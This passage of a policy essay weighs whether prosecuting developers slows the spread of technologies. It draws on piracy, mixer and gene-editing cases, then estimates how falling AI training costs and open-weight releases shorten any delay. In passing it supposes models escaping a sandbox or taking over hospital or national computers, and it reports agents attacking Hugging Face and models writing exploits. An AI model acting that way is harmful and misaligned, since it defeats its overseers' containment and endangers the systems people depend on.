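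By its own figures, the site kept growing. It claimed in November 2008 that about 25 million computers were sharing files through it, and its operators said in 2014 that its visitors had doubled since 2011. These figures measure different things, but neither suggests a collapse. A raid in December 2014 took the site offline for about seven weeks, and volunteers put up hundreds of copies in the meantime. The site was small enough to copy easily. In 2012 one user had compressed its links to about 1.6 million downloads into a 90-megabyte file.

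The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with its neighbours and estimated that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% in the six months after April 2009, while music sales rose by 36%. They were studying a new law, in force from 1 April, that helped copyright owners identify file sharers. The verdict came 16 days later, so the timing doesn't show which of the two caused the changes. The law is the more likely cause, because it threatened millions of users rather than the four men on trial. The effect had almost disappeared after six months, which Adermon and Liang attributed to weak enforcement.

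Users could also go elsewhere. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites or got around the block. When providers blocked 19 sites at once the following year, affected users made about 12% more visits to paid streaming services. A good legal substitute helped, and Spotify had launched in Sweden only months before the trial. Even if music piracy had fallen steadily after the verdict, cheap streaming would have been a plausible reason.

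The trial also made the defendants popular. Less than two months after the verdict, Sweden's Pirate Party won 7.1% of the vote and a seat in the European Parliament.

### Tornado Cash: sanctions and arrests

Anyone can see payments on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" that hides who paid whom. Many users put the same amount into a shared pool, and each later withdraws it to a new address, so an observer can't tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. The more people use the pool, the better it hides each of them. Tornado Cash runs on the ledger itself, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the software.

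On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. Two days later Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of its three creators.

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It held that he had developed and maintained a tool that laundered over $2 billion, according to the Dutch judiciary's announcement, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024). He left detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, published by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for the industry, gives no date for the hearing but mentions hopes for 2027.

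US authorities arrested a second creator, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that in April 2026 a judge heard his request for an acquittal. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October retrial on the two undecided charges and that Storm was free on $2 million bail that spring. The third creator, Roman Semenov, also faces US charges, but police do not appear to have caught him.

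Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the August 2022 sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum dropped 74%, from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, in data up to December 2023. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) puts the fall at 83% over roughly the first eight weeks.

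*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers three blockchains and reports that Tornado Cash deposits fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions. That may exaggerate the change on Ethereum, because the starting figure of 3,800 deposits a week, given as an average, is probably closer to a peak. The paper counts only about 202,000 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, that total would have taken just over a year to reach, but Tornado Cash had been running for more than two and a half years before the sanctions.

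The sanctions probably caused most of the fall. They applied to users as well as makers, and other companies helped enforce them. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to it, and major digital wallets disabled access or displayed warnings. As people left, the pools hid the remaining users less well, which gave them a reason to leave too. Pertsev's arrest may also have alarmed users, but it came so close to the sanctions that the two effects can't be separated in the usage data. Cristodaro and colleagues also had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

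Storm was arrested a year later, six days after a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, so the effects of the arrest and the ruling are hard to separate. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large "builders", the businesses that assemble Ethereum payments into blocks, stopped including Tornado Cash payments after the ruling. They take this as evidence that legal clarity changed behaviour, but fear of being arrested like Storm could explain it just as well.

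Later events suggest that prosecuting the developers did little to deter users. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), when Pertsev had already been convicted and Storm was awaiting trial. If fear of prosecution had been keeping users away, they should have stayed away after the sanctions ended. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery by June 2025, but only three months had passed. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, followed deposits into 2026 and reports that they passed their pre-sanctions peak by about 6%, with a third fewer depositors.

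A few heavy users can distort such totals. On 23 July 2026, Tornado Cash had its busiest day of the year to that point, with about $57 million in deposits. A single hacker accounted for $44 million of that, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). The number of depositors is a better guide to how widely people use the tool, though one person can use many addresses.

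Mixing had also begun to recover elsewhere before the sanctions ended. NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did* reports that Cambridge researchers estimated about 16,000 mixer transactions in 2023, 21,000 in 2024 and 32,000 in 2025. These totals are too low to match the weekly Ethereum counts, so the researchers must have counted differently, but their estimate doubled over the two years in which both men were convicted.

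Most of the activity now goes through Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of suspicious addresses. The threat of prison may have encouraged developers to build such checks, though the sanctions gave them the same incentive. *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, concludes that sanctions did not eliminate demand. According to NewsBTC, the sanctions were better at driving out ordinary people who wanted privacy than at driving out criminals.

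Arresting developers has a more direct effect if the service depends on them. Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer, needed a server that its founders ran. It stopped mixing in April 2024, when US authorities arrested them and seized the server. Whether a service depends on its developers may also matter in court. At Storm's hearing, the judge asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be.

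### He Jiankui and gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018, and a third child followed in 2019. China had no specific law against making gene-edited babies, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. A court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

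No other team announced such a birth in the seven years after his announcement, probably because something held them back. Scientists first reported editing human embryos in April 2015, and one team produced a baby within the next three and a half years. At that rate, two more teams on average would have done so in seven years, with about a 14% chance of none (e^−2 ≈ 0.14). One case is a weak basis for a rate, but the method was also becoming more familiar, which should have made another attempt more likely.

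Prison is only one possible reason other scientists have waited. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days of the announcement, and his university dismissed him, both long before he was sentenced. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to try it. Laboratory research also gave scientists a reason to wait, because it found that cutting an embryo's DNA sometimes destroyed a large piece of a chromosome.

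Licensing seems to have stopped at least one willing scientist. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in June 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, though everyone in his field knew what had happened to He's career. That October, before the Chinese court had sent anyone to prison, Russia's health ministry said it was too early for such work, and Rebrikov does not appear to have gone ahead.

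Demand for embryo editing was also low. If each parent carries one copy of the gene for a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, about three-quarters of their embryos will not develop it. A fertility clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one without editing. Editing is medically necessary only for the rare couples who can't produce a healthy embryo, although many more parents might want it if it could safely make their children taller or cleverer.

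Investors returned to embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether the technique could be made safe. According to press reports, its backers included Sam Altman, and it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. Both companies said they would start with safety research, and neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. He Jiankui's imprisonment may have made such companies more careful, but it did not keep investors away permanently.

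### What made the delays longer or shorter

The table compares the four technologies and AI on the same features. For training, "cost of copying" means the cost of building an equally capable model from scratch. The last column shows what happened to the older technologies and gives a forecast for AI.

| Technology | Cost of copying | Rare equipment or staff | Capable makers | Public demand | Effect on spread |
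|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Almost nothing | None | Programmers in dozens of countries | Low | None visible |
| The Pirate Bay | Almost nothing | None | Many | Very high | Interruptions of days or weeks |
| Tornado Cash | Low for the code, but a new pool needs a crowd | Specialist programmers | A modest number | Moderate, but strong among criminals | Use down by about three-quarters for over two years, mostly because of sanctions |
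| Gene-edited babies | High, since each needs new embryos and a pregnancy | Embryologists and a fertility clinic | Probably dozens of teams | Low | No other announced birth in seven years, for several reasons |
| Training a frontier model | Up to billions of dollars | Tens of thousands of advanced chips and experienced engineers | A handful of companies | Very high | Months if rivals carry on, longer if they all stop |
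| Running published weights | Almost nothing | One powerful server, or less for small models | Anyone with moderate skill | Very high | Little, once copies are out |

How easily a technology can be copied seems to matter most. Arresting Zimmermann would not have removed PGP from anyone's computer, and the police could seize The Pirate Bay's servers but not the copies of its links. Tornado Cash was a partial exception, because anyone could copy its code but not its user base. The sanctions drove users away, which made the software less useful even though its code had not changed.

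Technologies that require rare equipment and staff spread more slowly because more people have to agree to help. A programmer can release an encryption tool alone, but a scientist who wants to make a gene-edited baby needs an embryologist, a clinic and willing parents, any of whom may refuse or tell the authorities. He Jiankui got past some of these obstacles with forged documents, which became part of the case against him.

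Prosecuting one maker achieves less when many others are capable of making the same technology, and others replace him faster when demand is high. File-sharers had dozens of other sites to choose from, and advertisers would pay any site that attracted those users. Low demand can make a prosecution look more effective than it was, because few people would have used the technology anyway. This is a particular problem in the gene-editing case.

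Four cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, since the technologies differ in so many ways. They may also make prosecution look less effective than it is, because programs that become famous have usually spread before prosecutors notice them, while makers whom prosecutors scare into quitting early may go unrecorded.

### Why AI belongs in the table twice

Training a frontier model is most like making a gene-edited baby. Both need scarce equipment and skilled people willing to cooperate, and the state can intervene before there is anything to copy. Netscape and Microsoft, the browser companies of the 1990s, are another good precedent. Like them, the leading AI developers are large and visible and have global sales to protect, so they would probably obey a clear rule even if they disliked it.

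Prosecuting an AI executive, however, would probably not cause a seven-year delay. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, while almost no one could make money from gene-edited babies in 2019. Most of He Jiankui's profession also thought he had done something shameful, and many governments had banned it. Building the most capable model possible still earns AI researchers prestige among their peers, and the US and Chinese governments both want their own companies to succeed. A prosecutor who charged the head of an AI developer would therefore have much less help from the rest of the field.

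Running a published model is much more like using PGP or The Pirate Bay. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes about 500 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of one server with eight advanced chips, and anyone can rent such a server for perhaps a few tens of dollars an hour. Smaller models run on a laptop.

The Tornado Cash sanctions suggest that threatening users and the companies that serve them could still reduce casual use of a model, since most people would rather use a convenient website than set up a server. But the hackers who used Tornado Cash had a strong reason to put up with inconvenience, and so would someone who wanted a model to help with a serious crime. Reducing casual use would therefore help mainly against petty crime.

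Once an open-weight developer publishes a model, others can copy it, so prosecutors who want to slow its spread have to act before then. Investigators opened their case on Zimmermann about 20 months after he released PGP, his encryption program.

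## How falling training costs shorten the delay

The objection based on falling costs is that prosecuting executives at today's leading developers only postpones a given capability. This holds if the capability gets cheaper to build every year, more developers can then afford it, and the threat of prosecution does not deter all of these newcomers.

Whether prosecutors can reach the newcomers depends on who they are and where they live. If prosecutors can't reach them, current estimates of training costs imply a delay of between one and six years for a newcomer with a hundredth of a leader's budget. The delay ends for all newcomers once somebody publishes a model with the same capability.

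### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The cost of training an AI program to a given level of performance can fall much faster. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chip improvements at the usual rate would have reduced the cost only to about $250.

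Better methods explain much of the rest of the fall in training costs. These include new model designs, but *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that better training data may matter more. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now spend billions of dollars on selected text, text generated by other models, and practice tasks.

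Developers can also copy a more capable model through distillation, which means training a small model on the larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its "teacher", BERT, and took 3% as much computation to train. But distillation makes a capability cheaper only after one developer has paid the full cost of building it, so a law that stopped that developer would also delay the cheap copies.

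### How fast the cost is falling

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly three each year. Their margin of error for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of how developers improve their models.

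Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six. They combined 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation raises capability, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the computation needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

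The weak point is k, the factor by which training costs fall each year. The estimate comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. One generation implies a factor of 4 and another implies 20. Ho and colleagues (2025) give an overall range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

Both papers mainly measure how much methods have improved. A prosecutor would be more interested in how quickly others can repeat what a leading developer has done. Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he recorded the least computation anyone had used to reach it and how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold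 a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

These figures are uncertain. The fall was about twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another, and a single unusually wasteful or efficient model can change the estimated rate for its level. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on these benchmarks. One critic raised such objections in the comments on Scher's post, but agreed that three times a year was too low for catching up. Scher forecast that a developer would need about 20 times less computation a year later to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic forecast about 13 times less. Scher's overall estimate is also 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

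Epoch AI's later best guess for all stages of training is tenfold growth a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. In its review of the evidence, Epoch mentions a criticism that the 2024 method might overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

There is also evidence that small developers gain less from better methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares older and newer designs at different scales, attributes 72% of the measured gain to replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In very small training runs, the improvements it tested reduced the computation needed by a combined factor of only about eight. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating to runs of 10^23 operations gives a reduction of more than 20,000 times, or about 2.2 times a year. But the largest experiments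 used only 10^18 operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

Prices provide a rough check. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher quotes, found that the price of getting a given benchmark performance from a model fell 5 to 10 times a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, they attributed about three times a year to better algorithms. These are prices for running models, though, and the cost of training could fall at a different rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's 2025 guess of about four times a year.

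Nearly all the estimates support the objection's claim that training costs fall, and most put the decline at severalfold a year, but they don't establish a particular rate. The threefold estimate looks too low for recent models if it leaves out most of their later training, and the 60-fold estimate depends heavily on a few unusual cases.

### From a yearly rate to a number of years

Suppose a capability costs C to build today, an undeterred developer can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The developer can afford the capability when that equals B, which happens after

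T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If prosecution deters everyone who can spend more than B and nobody else, T is the longest delay it can produce. The table applies the formula to a capability that costs $100 million today and a developer with $1 million. The third column also assumes that chips get 1.4 times cheaper each year. The last column shows how long better methods take to cut the necessary computation tenfold, which matters for legal limits on computation.

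| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years from $100 million to $1 million | The same, with cheaper chips | Years for a tenfold cut in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The earlier illustration assumed that training costs halve each year, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $31 million after five years. If costs fell sixfold each year, the same drop would take less than two years.

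The delay depends a lot on the undeterred developer's budget. A start-up or a government laboratory with $20 million could afford the $100 million capability after about 18 months if training costs fall threefold a year, and after 11 months if they fall sixfold. If the budget of the developer with $1 million grew by half each year, the wait under a sixfold annual fall would shorten from 2.6 years to 2.1.

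The right value of g also depends on what the law has stopped leaders from doing. Scher's rates of 16 and 60 describe how fast costs fell after somebody had built, and usually released, a model with the capability. Followers could train on its outputs, and they knew that the goal was achievable. If fear of prosecution stops every leader from training the model, followers have neither advantage, and a rate of three or six is more plausible. If a leader trains the model but keeps it inside the company, followers may learn that it exists but can't easily distil it. An offence that covers training could therefore delay followers longer than one that covers only release.

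The formula overstates what newcomers can do because it counts only the computation for a successful training run. A developer also has to pay engineers, buy data and run experiments that fail. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If better data is the main reason a run needs less computation, the developer spends part of the saving on data. Someone with exactly $1 million would probably have to wait longer than the table suggests.

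### How quickly open-weight models follow

A newcomer doesn't need to train a model if another developer publishes one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the lag at about three months.

For hacking, the lag appears to be slightly longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind closed models.

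These estimates may understate the lag, because developers can train for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also consider practical work. They say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, yet judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

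Better methods alone can't explain such short lags. If an open-weight developer with a tenth of a leader's computation caught up in four months without help, the computation needed would have to fall tenfold in that time, or a thousandfold in a year, which is far faster than any of the main estimates. Open-weight developers must be copying from the leaders, spending more on their main training runs than their total budgets suggest, or doing better on benchmarks than in real work. All three are probably true to some extent.

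If the leaders of open-weight developers keep publishing, a capability that one company releases in January may be free to download by the summer, and training costs no longer matter. The years in the table apply only if nobody publishes the weights. Threatening to prosecute executives at every closed developer but at no open one would therefore do little to slow the spread of a capability that had already appeared.

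AISI treats the lag as preparation time. People who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without the safeguards. Even a few extra months could be valuable, as long as defenders have access to the closed models then. An executive who released nothing to anyone for fear of prosecution would delay the defenders as well.

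### What happens to a limit of 10^25 operations

The better methods that lower training costs also weaken laws that define a dangerous model by the computation used to train it, such as the pause in the Sanders bill, which has a reported threshold of 10^25 operations. Once these methods have cut the necessary computation tenfold, a run of 10^24 operations can produce a model as capable as one that took 10^25 when the law passed. That takes about 2.1 years if the necessary computation falls threefold each year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. Cheaper chips don't have this effect because the threshold is set in operations, not dollars.

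Developers can already train very capable models without exceeding the limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, whose training took about twice the limit, a capability score of 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scores 148. GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, scores 150 and took roughly 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though that estimate is speculative. So a developer that obeyed the limit could have come close to GPT-5 within six months, with about a tenth of the computation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling from its models, so some of Kimi's efficiency may have come from the models of a company that would have been over the limit.

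Legislators could let a regulator lower the limit every year. To offset a sixfold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall from 10^25 operations to about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. By then about 46 H100 chips could reach it in a month. A university department can rent that many, so thousands of harmless projects would need permission. Investigators who had been watching a handful of companies would have to watch all of these projects.

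The regulator would also have to guess how fast the computation needed to train a given model is falling. If it lowered the limit sixfold a year, after three years the limit would be eight times too strict if the true rate was threefold, or about 19 times too lax if it was 16-fold. Better evidence would help, but the companies that know most about recent gains keep their methods secret. A law could require them to tell the regulator in confidence how much computation their methods save.

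Defining the offence by what a model can do avoids this erosion. A model that can break out of a standard sandbox is equally dangerous whether it took 10^25 operations to train or 10^23. But since nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, the offence would depend on tests during training. A large company can run these tests at intervals and stop when the model passes a danger threshold. A group of five people with rented chips might never run them, and prosecutors would struggle to prove recklessness if nothing had suggested that such a small training run could be dangerous.

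Developers could still be required to test any training run that uses more than a fairly low threshold of computation. Whether they could continue would depend on the results. If the threshold were too low, some harmless projects would have to run unnecessary tests, but this would burden them much less than a ban.

Developers could still get around a training limit in two ways. The first is to distil a model from a rival's, because the usual count of operations includes only the smaller model's training. A law could count the larger model's training too, but the developer may not know how much computation the rival used. It might be simpler to forbid distillation from any model above the limit without the regulator's approval. The second is to use more computation when running the model. Current reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, so a model with modest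 training can sometimes do better by thinking for longer. A limit on training doesn't cover that extra computation.

### The newest models stay expensive

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given capability costs less over time, so more people can build it, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a more capable model. The company that built last year's best model can therefore build a better one for the same money.

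They illustrate this with three developers. A large company is the first able to build a model with a new capability. Further improvements let a medium-sized company build such a model, and eventually an individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. Its lead can even grow, because leading companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

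The best reply to the claim that falling costs make prosecution pointless is that each new danger is likely to appear first in a model from one of a few large companies, whose leaders prosecutors can identify. Deterring those leaders delays that danger by up to T years, and deterring them again delays the next one. The law can therefore affect who builds a model that could take over a hospital's or a country's computers, even if it doesn't stop anyone from building GPT-4 in 2026.

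The reply works less well if prosecution holds the leading developers at a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues note that when further improvement stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, smaller developers catch up with the leaders. A legal limit would have a similar effect if only the leaders obeyed it. They would stay at the permitted level while others caught up, and the first developer to exceed the limit would be one that the law had failed to deter.

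A shrinking lead could also make the public less safe. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use their best models to detect attacks made with weaker ones. This works in computer security, where defenders can use a stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker does. It may not work in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a pathogen designed with a weaker one. Delaying everyone makes most sense for dangers like engineered pathogens. For hacking, a delay that let attackers catch up with defenders might do more harm than good.

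### What followers take from the leaders

The formula treats the yearly fall in cost as something that happens whatever the leaders do. In fact they cause much of it. Suppose leading companies account for a share s of the yearly gain in efficiency, measured in logarithms so that successive gains add up. If they stop contributing, the logarithm of the yearly fall shrinks from ln(g) to (1 − s) × ln(g), and the delay becomes

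T / (1 − s)

If training costs fall sixfold each year, a developer with $1 million waits 2.6 years to afford a capability that now costs $100 million. If the leading developers supply half of that gain and stop supplying it, the cost falls only about 2.4-fold a year and the wait doubles to 5.1 years. If they supply 80% of the gain, the wait is nearly 13 years.

Nobody appears to have measured s, but there are reasons to think it is large. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern language model. These companies can afford more experiments, and researchers need large experiments because some ideas work in small models but fail in big ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

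Followers copy new models quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, sometimes with much less computation. In both cases, followers benefited from knowing that such a model could be built.

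Followers also train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the computation a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold if the follower wants a broadly capable model. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Still, distillation doesn't require enormous amounts of text. Someone can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about four billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, Anthropic's model. Distillation would be much harder if leaders offered their most powerful models only to selected customers.

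But T/(1 − s) is the delay if every leading company stops contributing, which a threat of prosecution is unlikely to achieve. Deterring one company out of five would remove only part of s, and its researchers might take their ideas to the other four. Followers would also have published methods that they hadn't yet fully used, so the slowdown might not begin for a year or more.

A limit on computation could backfire by pushing leading developers to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of computation already pushes smaller developers to try risky ideas that might greatly reduce how much they need. If the leading developers' best researchers did the same, and their methods leaked, training costs could fall faster than before. A law meant to slow the spread of a capability would work better if it restricted dangerous models and the release of their weights, rather than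 large training runs alone.

### Running many copies

Someone who trains or downloads a dangerous model also has to pay to run it, and Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies can run many more copies, or run them faster. How much protection this gives depends on how many copies are needed to cause harm.

A few agents may be enough for hacking. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Even a large group of agents might be affordable. If one rented server could run 20 agents at once, the 700 that allegedly attacked Hugging Face would need 35 servers. Renting those servers for two and a half days at $30 an hour each would cost about $63,000.

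On the same assumptions, a project that needed a million copies, such as an attempt to automate most AI research, would take 50,000 servers with 400,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as OpenAI used to train Astra. It would cost $1.5 million an hour, which only a few companies and governments could pay, even if the model was free. Fear of prosecution could therefore delay the automation of AI research longer than it could keep a hacking model scarce, because the people who own enough chips are easier to find than the people who have a copy of the weights.

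## Developers whom prosecutors cannot reach, and measures that might

As costs fall, more developers can afford to build dangerous models, but some of them would still fear prosecution. Prosecutors could charge the chief executive of a San Francisco start-up as easily as the head of OpenAI. It is harder to deter companies abroad, governments and their contractors, small or anonymous groups, and people who run a model that someone else has published.

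### Companies abroad

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in November. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI also publish their models' weights. The best-known European developer, Mistral AI in Paris, released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. That model has about a quarter as many parameters as K3.

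US courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly states otherwise. Getting the defendant into court is harder. A US federal trial can't begin without him, the United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. The two countries do sometimes cooperate. In July 2026, at Shanghai's airport, Chinese police handed over an American suspected of serious violent crimes, according to CRI's *Cina* (2026), a Chinese state radio report. But China gave up nothing by returning a foreign suspect, whereas Moonshot's executives run one of its most admired companies.

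Friendly countries can be nearly as difficult. France doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Extradition treaties also usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. If only the United States banned training above a certain limit, and police arrested Mistral's chief executive in Rome, an Italian court would normally have to refuse to hand him over.

France would have to pass a similar law and prosecute him itself. At present Europe relies on fines. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations normally has to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

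### Governments and their contractors

Developers in a secret national-security programme are harder to prosecute than those at a company, because the state that would prosecute them has told them to do the work. Some other state-backed AI is no harder to regulate than a company's. For example, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published a model called Apertus in 2025, and Switzerland is unlikely to hide it from its own regulators.

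Criminal laws often exempt government programmes. The US hacking law doesn't apply to lawfully authorised intelligence activity. In Britain, a government minister can authorise intelligence officers to do things abroad that would otherwise be crimes. US courts also presume that the word "person" in a law doesn't include the government. The nuclear law that Sanders and Casar cite as a model for their penalties allows decades in prison for private bomb-makers, but it didn't stop the US government from having about 31,000 warheads in 1967.

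Even without an exemption, governments rarely prosecute people for doing what they were told was legal. After 2001, CIA officers waterboarded prisoners in a programme that Justice Department lawyers had approved. In 2009 the attorney general, Eric Holder, said he would not prosecute anyone who had relied on the lawyers' advice in good faith, and three years later he closed the last two investigations without charges. David Passaro, a CIA contractor, went to prison for beating a detainee who later died, but nobody had authorised the beating.

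If a law applied only to private developers, a chief executive who feared prison for exceeding a training limit could offer to build the model for the defence department and so avoid prosecution. The model might then be finished without delay, with fewer outsiders able to check it. But the government would probably not sell or publish the model, so it would spread more slowly. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would have officials plan for permanent federal oversight, with nationalisation among the options, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. If the government took over the leading developers, it would need some other check, such as independent inspectors with access to secret work.

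People who develop AI for foreign governments are even harder to prosecute. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister was immune from other countries' criminal courts, and lower officials are generally immune for official acts, though states disagree about the exceptions. Even where immunity is disputed, the accused are hard to arrest. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in 2014, and none of them appears to have stood trial.

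Contractors are more exposed to arrest. US prosecutors allege that Xu Zewei, while working for a private firm in Shanghai, hacked universities to steal Covid research on the orders of China's security ministry. Punto Informatico's *Estradato negli USA hacker del gruppo Silk Typhoon* reports that police arrested him at Milan's Malpensa airport in July 2025, when he arrived on holiday. Italy extradited him in April 2026 over China's objections, according to The Straits Times' *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said the Americans had the wrong man. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large when Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research* (2026) reported the case.

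Xu's arrest should worry other contractors who travel abroad. Italy could extradite Xu because hacking is a crime there too, but it couldn't extradite a developer on the same basis for training a large model, which isn't a crime there.

### What a treaty could change

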